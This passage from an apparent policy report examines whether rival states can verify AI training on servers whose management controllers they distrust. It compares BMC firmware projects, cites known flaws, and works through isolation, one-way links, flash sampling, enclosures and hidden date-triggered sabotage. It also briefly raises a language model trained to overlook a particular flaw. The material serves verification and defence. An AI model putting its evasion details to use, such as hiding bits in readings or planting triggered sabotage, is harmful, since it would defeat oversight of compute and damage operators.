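Five of the six companies on OpenBMC's steering committee are American. Chinese companies can still use the code, but Huawei has started a separate project, openUBMC, based on its own controller software. Huawei has been developing servers since 2003, according to openUBMC's report of a speech by one of its directors. openUBMC (2025) reported that the project's development committee held its first meeting in Shenzhen on 18 July 2025, with representatives of more than 30 companies, including server makers, telecoms operators and firmware suppliers.

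OpenBMC lets a Chinese operator read foreign code, whereas openUBMC's code comes from a Chinese company. That helps an operator who fears an American supplier, but Huawei has a large influence over the project. According to openUBMC's main page, Kunpeng, Huawei's server-processor business, supplies the controller's operating system and framework as matched releases. The project promises open interfaces to these parts, which does not mean it will publish their source. The project's licence, like Apache's, lets server makers keep their changes secret.

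Other companies can boot their own firmware on Kunpeng's controllers. Kunpeng's *Secure Boot Application for Partners' BMC* describes a "partner mode", in which a signature on the fingerprint of the partner's certificate extends the chain of trust to the partner's firmware. Kunpeng presumably makes that signature, so a partner needs Kunpeng's approval only once, even if it later updates its firmware. The partners are server makers, so a data centre that buys from one would still depend on that maker's key.

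### How six products do

| Product | Can outsiders read all the source? | Does it rebuild to the shipped file? | Does the owner hold the key? | Is the layer beneath open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's GB200 controllers | Much of it, but not all | No known match | Probably not; NVIDIA signs | No |
| Intel's D50DNP board | The public base; not the power-supply files | No known match, but Intel names the revisions | No sign of it; Intel signs | No |
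| Dell Open Server Manager | The public base; unclear for Dell's additions | No known match | No, only Dell | No |
| HPE ProLiant Gen11 with Canopy | Yes, except the bootblock | The owner compiles it, so no match is needed | Yes, after the transfer | No |
| Oxide's service processor | Yes, for its operating system | No known match | Probably not; Oxide signs | No |
| openUBMC on a Kunpeng board | Unclear for the operating system and framework | No known match | Usually the server maker does | No |

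The owner of an HPE server can skip the second test only for its own purposes. A verifier would still need to rebuild the firmware to find out what the owner had compiled.

### Flaws in OpenBMC itself

OpenBMC has had serious flaws even though its code is open. In version 2.9, an attacker could bypass the login and take full control by sending specially crafted IPMI messages, according to *CVE-2021-39296* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

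IBM disclosed at least four flaws in its version of OpenBMC between May and August 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7254* (2026) describes one that let anyone on the network disrupt the controller on Power11 servers without logging in. A worse one, described in IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), let users with read-only access to settings make themselves administrators on Power10 and Power11. The controller could also write a password into its audit log, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8058* (2026). The August flaw, in the Power10 firmware update process, let an administrator run code on the controller under certain conditions, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18849* (2026). IBM has fixed the flaws, but its notices don't show which came from the shared code and which from IBM's additions.

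Two OpenBMC servers can also differ a lot in how well they protect their firmware. OpenBMC's developer introduction still lists "Verified Boot", which checks signatures at start-up, as a feature in progress. IBM and others have built it for their own machines, but a buyer can't assume a server has it just because it runs OpenBMC.

Testing is uneven as well. OpenBMC compiles its members' changes and runs them on an emulated controller, but Canopy says the project's larger test suite isn't part of this process, so most developers never see it run on their work. Canopy runs 12 tests in an emulator and 13 on a real HPE server for each proposed change. Such tests find broken functions but would be unlikely to find a backdoor, which is designed to leave everything else working.

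### Who would actually read the code?

Sceptics point out that being able to read code doesn't mean anyone does. The Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the internet, before researchers reported it in 2014. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in the compression tool xz only because remote logins had become half a second slower. A trusted volunteer had planted it, and one crucial piece was in the downloadable packages but not the public code repository, so reading the repository would not have been enough.

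Ordinary buyers leave reading the code to others, but a state that suspected its rival of hiding something in an AI cluster's controllers would have the motive and money to read it. It could read one version thoroughly, freeze it, and then review only the changes. This answers the objection fairly well for firmware that stays the same for months. But a deliberate flaw can still look like an ordinary mistake, and a state that found a useful flaw might keep it for its own spies instead of reporting it.

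AI systems greatly reduce the work of reading firmware code. Language models helped Moore find the 123 flaws, and most of that firmware was closed, so the models were useful without the original source. If the work keeps shrinking, each side of an agreement could audit every release before installing it, and small suppliers' code could get the scrutiny that only popular code gets now. Each state would want to use its own models, because a model from the other side might have been trained to overlook a particular flaw.

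Published source also saves auditors less effort when models can work out what a closed program does, although it still helps when a maker encrypts its firmware, as HPE does for iLO 5. It is unclear from Moore's count how many flaws the models missed, and a clean audit would not prove that a program was safe, whether its source was open or closed. Attackers can run the same models on the same code, so a maker that is slow to adopt the community's fixes leaves its customers exposed to publicly known flaws.

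An audit can't change which key the chip accepts. If a model found a backdoor in an HPE server running the owner's build of OpenBMC, the owner could remove it, sign the new image and install it the same day. On a Dell server with Open Server Manager, the owner would have to ask Dell to sign the new image.

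## How can two states use servers whose controllers neither fully trusts?

Two states can use such servers if they set up the building so that little depends on whether the controllers work as claimed. They can keep the management network inside the site, measure power with their own instruments, compare the controllers' firmware with an agreed copy, and enclose the racks so that almost nothing gets out unmonitored. The equipment would probably cost less than 1% of the price of the servers, but guards and inspections would add to that. These measures make theft and false reporting much harder, but they don't stop hostile code already in a controller from damaging its server on a preset date.

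### Separating the management network

In June 2023 the NSA and CISA advised operators to put their controllers on an isolated virtual network, let only a few administrative computers reach it, and limit or block its access to the internet, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. The agencies also said that if a controller needs the internet for an update, the firewall should allow only update traffic, and only during the download.

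Many operators still leave their controllers exposed to the internet. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that Moore found more than 86,000 exposed controllers, 54% of them with at least one critical flaw. Plumb's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that another team found over 36,000 exposed controllers with a 13-year-old flaw.

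Moore's stricter advice is to switch off IPMI and use only Redfish, and to use the controller's own port instead of sharing the host's. Moore also recommends giving each controller its own virtual network where possible, so that an intruder in one controller can't attack the next. This is awkward in a large cluster because a standard virtual-network tag allows only 4,094 networks, while 144 GB200 racks have 11,664 management sockets. Many switches can get the same effect by blocking traffic between their own ports.

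Rival states should connect the controllers through separate cables and switches rather than rely on a virtual network, which exists only in the settings of a switch whose maker one side may distrust. Inspectors also have to trace the cables, because network maps show the intended network and almost never the real one, as Moore (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap*.

Putting the controllers on a separate network stops a distant maker or intruder from sending them commands. It requires some extra switches and prevents staff from repairing servers from another city. But each controller stays connected to its host, and Moore writes that network segmentation gives no protection when that connection is a PCIe bus.

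### A one-way link for telemetry

Some telemetry has to leave the site, but an ordinary network connection that lets readings out can also let commands in. A one-way link has no return path, because its optical fibre runs from a laser transmitter with no light sensor to a receiver with no laser. A computer inside the site collects readings from the controllers, puts them into a fixed format and sends them down the fibre.

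Passive splitters on the link give each state a copy of the light, so the prover can confirm that only the agreed report leaves and the verifier can confirm that nobody changes it on the way. Before the signal leaves the building, the prover's equipment receives it and resends it on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the timing or colour of the light.

The link doesn't guarantee that the readings are true. A controller can still hide a few bits in the last digits of the readings, so the states need to limit how detailed the reports are and how often they are sent.

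A one-way link has drawbacks too. The receiver can't request a lost report, so the sender has to number the reports and send each one more than once. Attestation becomes harder because it needs a fresh random number from outside. An inspector could carry that number into the building, which is slow but safer than adding a second, inbound link. The equipment should cost little, since the reports are so small that one link can serve a whole cluster.

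### Blocking updates from the host

On some servers, anyone with full rights on the host can install firmware on the controller, as the iLOBleed intruders may have done. Moore ranks closing this route second on a list of protections, after switching off IPMI. To close it, the operator disables the controller's host interface and stops the host's operating system from loading the drivers that use it. OpenBMC automatically gives administrator rights to IPMI commands from the host, and filters them only if the operator turns its filter on.

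This stops an intruder on the host from taking over the controller by that route. It protects only weakly against the prover, who can turn the interface back on, and against the maker, whose firmware enforces the setting. A physical lock would be stronger. Many flash chips have a write-protect pin, which a board designer could connect to a switch under a seal that both states check. No update could then change the locked area, even one with a valid signature. The controller would still need a small writable area for settings and logs, and it should never run code from there.

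The host can still update network cards and drives, which gives an attacker another route to the controller. The controller requests descriptions from the parts on its side links, and according to Moore it doesn't check signatures on the replies. A tampered network card could therefore attack the controller from inside the server.

The operator also loses the use of any host programs that manage the server through the controller. On NVIDIA's switch trays, an operator who unplugs the controller's network port and also closes the connection through the tray's operating system has no normal way to manage the tray.

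### Reading the flash chip from outside

A controller with altered firmware can lie about its version, but it can't interfere if someone reads its flash chip while it is off. Padvish's open-source iLO scanner also compares firmware with genuine versions, but it gets its copy from the running controller. With outside equipment, the procedure would have four steps:

1. The two states agree on a firmware image for each type of controller. Each keeps a copy and its fingerprint.
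2. Inspectors cut the mains power to the racks and only then draw the boards to check at random. If they announced the boards first, the prover could quickly restore clean firmware on them.
3. A technician connects a reader to the flash chip and copies its contents. On servers such as the DGX B300, the technician can first remove the module that carries the controller.
4. Both states compare the code in the copy with the agreed image. They examine settings and logs separately, because these differ from server to server.

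At 1 MB/s, reading a 128 MB chip takes about two minutes, so most of the work is opening and reassembling the server. A device that reads a flash chip can usually also write to it, so the prover has reason to fear that the inspectors might alter its contents. The prover's technician could then reread the chip with the prover's own equipment to confirm that nothing changed.

This comparison detects firmware that the prover or an intruder has altered. It doesn't detect hostile code in the agreed image, in the controller's silicon or in an extra chip elsewhere on the board. To find hidden hardware, inspectors would have to use X-rays or take parts to a laboratory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out protections against the world's most capable state attackers. According to MIRI, these protections include X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical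 testing. MIRI's survey leaves open whether even destroying a sample of servers would give inspectors the advantage over a determined attacker.

### How many boards do inspectors have to check?

Inspectors don't have to open every server. The arithmetic is the same as for sampled network records. If a fraction *p* of the boards is altered, *n* randomly chosen boards are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one altered board is

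*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the boards are altered, the chance that 300 randomly chosen boards include at least one altered board is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance is about the same for a cluster of 100,000 boards as for one of 10,000.

The formula assumes that every check is perfect. If a check recognises an altered board only with probability *d*, then *p* becomes *p* × *d*:

| Chance that a check recognises an altered board | Chance of finding at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
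|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

If checks miss half the alterations at random, inspectors can compensate by checking twice as many boards. This doesn't work if the checks miss half because the method can't detect a certain kind of alteration. A prover who knew that would use only that kind, and the inspectors would find nothing even if they checked every board. A second method, such as X-raying some of the boards, is then a better use of money than a larger sample.

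A large sample also helps little against an attacker who needs to alter only a few boards. If one board in 10,000 is altered, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it, even if every check is perfect. Sampling works best against large-scale cheating, which a hidden training run would probably require.

### Freezing firmware versions

The agreed image is useful only if it stays the same for a while. In a version freeze, both states approve one release for each component and install nothing else until a scheduled date. This prevents a maker from sending a hostile update during a crisis and gives experts on both sides time to examine the next release. A freeze does not remove any hostile code already in the approved release.

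Installing fixes only at set intervals leaves known flaws open in the meantime. If *r* flaws come to light per year and the states install fixes every *T* years, an average of *r* × *T* / 2 known flaws are waiting for a fix. IBM disclosed at least four flaws in its version of OpenBMC in four months of 2026, or about 12 a year. At that rate, an average of 1.5 known flaws would be open with quarterly updates and six with yearly updates.

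Some of these flaws would be serious. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login and gain more rights. TechSpot lists NVIDIA's OpenBMC-based systems among those affected by flaws in the IPMI login. A cluster whose versions were frozen that August could have kept such flaws for months after they became public.

Official advice is also moving towards faster repairs. In 2023 the US agencies suggested checking for controller updates monthly or quarterly, which would fit a quarterly freeze. CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies in June to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws. For some flaws, they must check whether an intruder has already got in, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases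 Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

The order doesn't cover a cluster under an international agreement, but the reasons for it still apply. A freeze is much safer if the management network is separate and the host interface is closed, because fewer people can reach the flaws. The states would also need an emergency procedure, in which both could receive the same fix, examine only what had changed, and install it on a few racks first. If one side could block a fix indefinitely, it could keep open a flaw it could exploit in the other's cluster.

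### Independent power and temperature sensors

The verifier can clamp its own probes around the racks' power cables and put thermometers and a flow meter on the cooling water. These instruments need their own wiring, because using a reading sent through the controller would again depend on trusting it.

Power and temperature also check each other. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the heat that water carries away is

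*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*,

where *m* is the mass of water flowing each second, *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. If water carried away all the heat of a 120 kW rack and warmed by 10°C, about 2.9 litres would have to flow through the rack every second. A controller can report that the rack is idle, but it can't make the water colder. In practice air removes part of the heat, so the inspectors would have to measure that too.

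These sensors reveal undeclared racks and false power readings, but the verifier can't use them to identify forbidden work unless it analyses rapid changes in power. The sensors also help the prover. If a controller secretly lowered the GPUs' power limits, the meter would show the same job using less power than before.

### Enclosing the racks

An enclosure is meant to keep a possibly hostile controller from communicating with anyone outside. In MIRI's example, eight racks and their management network sit inside a sheet-metal room, and data can leave only through monitored fibre. The design also includes filters and jammers, and its cooling water falls through air in a transparent tank to break the path for sound. A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel. Inspectors can test the metal walls by turning on a jammer inside and measuring its signal outside.

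MIRI's estimate of at most $150,000 for eight racks excludes guards and inspections. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and nobody has built the design, so states would want to test a prototype first. Technicians would also have to pass through a guarded door for every repair.

The design tolerates a leak of a few kilobits per second because that is too slow for stealing a large model. But even at 1 kb/s, a 128-bit shutdown code would arrive in about an eighth of a second. An enclosure built to this standard therefore protects the prover's secrets much better than it protects the servers from a hidden command. However, the attacker would need a receiver inside the enclosure to pick up the command, and inspectors could look for one.

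### A cluster of 144 racks

Suppose state A operates 144 GB200 racks bought from a company in state B, and B checks that A keeps to a limit on training. The racks hold 10,368 GPUs in 2,592 compute trays and cost $576 million, at the $4 million per rack that MIRI assumes. A distrusts the controller firmware that B's company wrote, and B worries that A has replaced it.

| Measure | In this cluster | Cost |
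|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | 11,664 sockets, with no cable leaving the site | Extra switches; no repairs from another city |
| One-way link | One temperature and one power figure per rack per minute | A fibre link with splitters |
| No updates from the host | Host interface off in every compute tray | Loss of some management programs |
| Flash comparison | 300 compute trays and 300 switch trays per inspection | About four days of downtime |
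| Version freeze | Joint updates every three months | Each flaw stays open for six weeks on average |
| Independent sensors | Probes on 1,152 power shelves, meters on the cooling water | Probes, wiring and staff to watch them |
| Enclosures | 18 rooms of eight racks | $0.6–2.7 million, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price |

The inspectors need separate samples of the compute trays and the switch trays, because A could alter only one kind. At half an hour per tray, 600 trays take 300 hours of work, which ten teams could finish in four working days. The cluster is off during that time. If the hardware lasts five years, the downtime wastes about $1.3 million of its value per inspection, so two or three inspections a year could cost more than the enclosures.

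B gets good evidence from this. B's power probes don't depend on the controllers, and if A altered 1% of the compute trays, one inspection would have about a 95% chance of detecting it, provided the checks work. A's secrets are also fairly safe, because the one-way link could carry at most 38 bits per second of hidden data. Leaking a 70-billion-parameter model at that rate would take more than 400 years.

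Repairs are the weakest point. A tray that goes back to the maker may still contain secrets, and a replacement may contain new firmware. A should remove the drives and flash chips from broken trays before returning them, even if that voids the warranty. Inspectors should read the flash chips of every new tray before it enters an enclosure.

### Is containment enough?

Containment doesn't require anyone to understand the controller. Experts could study its firmware for years and still miss a flaw, but they can much more easily check whether a cable leaves the room. Containment also works against makers, intruders and dishonest employees. A controller with no outside link can't send out stolen data or receive new instructions, and verifiers can detect its false readings with their own instruments. This may be enough for an agreement about how much training takes place, because each side mainly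 needs to know that the other would probably get caught if it cheated on a useful scale.

The case against this arrangement is that sabotage doesn't require communication. B's company could have put an instruction in the main controllers' original firmware to shut down or damage every server on a certain date. The flash comparison wouldn't detect the instruction, because it would be part of the agreed image. The version freeze would keep it there, and the enclosure wouldn't stop it from running.

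A could look for such an instruction by running a few racks with their clocks set several months ahead, so that they would fail before the rest. This would expose code triggered by a calendar date, but not code triggered by its own count of operating hours or by a particular pattern of work. The code could even be triggered by a halt in the maker's updates, in which case isolating the cluster would set it off.

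A's chances of recovery depend on what the code does. If it only switches the servers off, technicians could rewrite the flash chips from outside. At ten minutes per controller, twenty technicians would need about 22 hours for the 2,592 main controllers. But they would need a firmware image that lacks the hostile code and that the controllers still accept, and in a conflict B's company might refuse to sign one. A should therefore keep older signed versions in storage, or buy servers that accept its own key. If the code destroys processors by raising their voltage, new firmware can't repair them. Only voltage limits wired into the boards before delivery would protect against this.

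B could use the attack only once, and the fear of losing its company's foreign sales would deter it much more in peacetime than in war. A could accept the risk for a cluster that it can do without for a few months. It shouldn't run its air defence or power grid on that cluster, and would be wise to keep some computing power on servers with different controllers and firmware.
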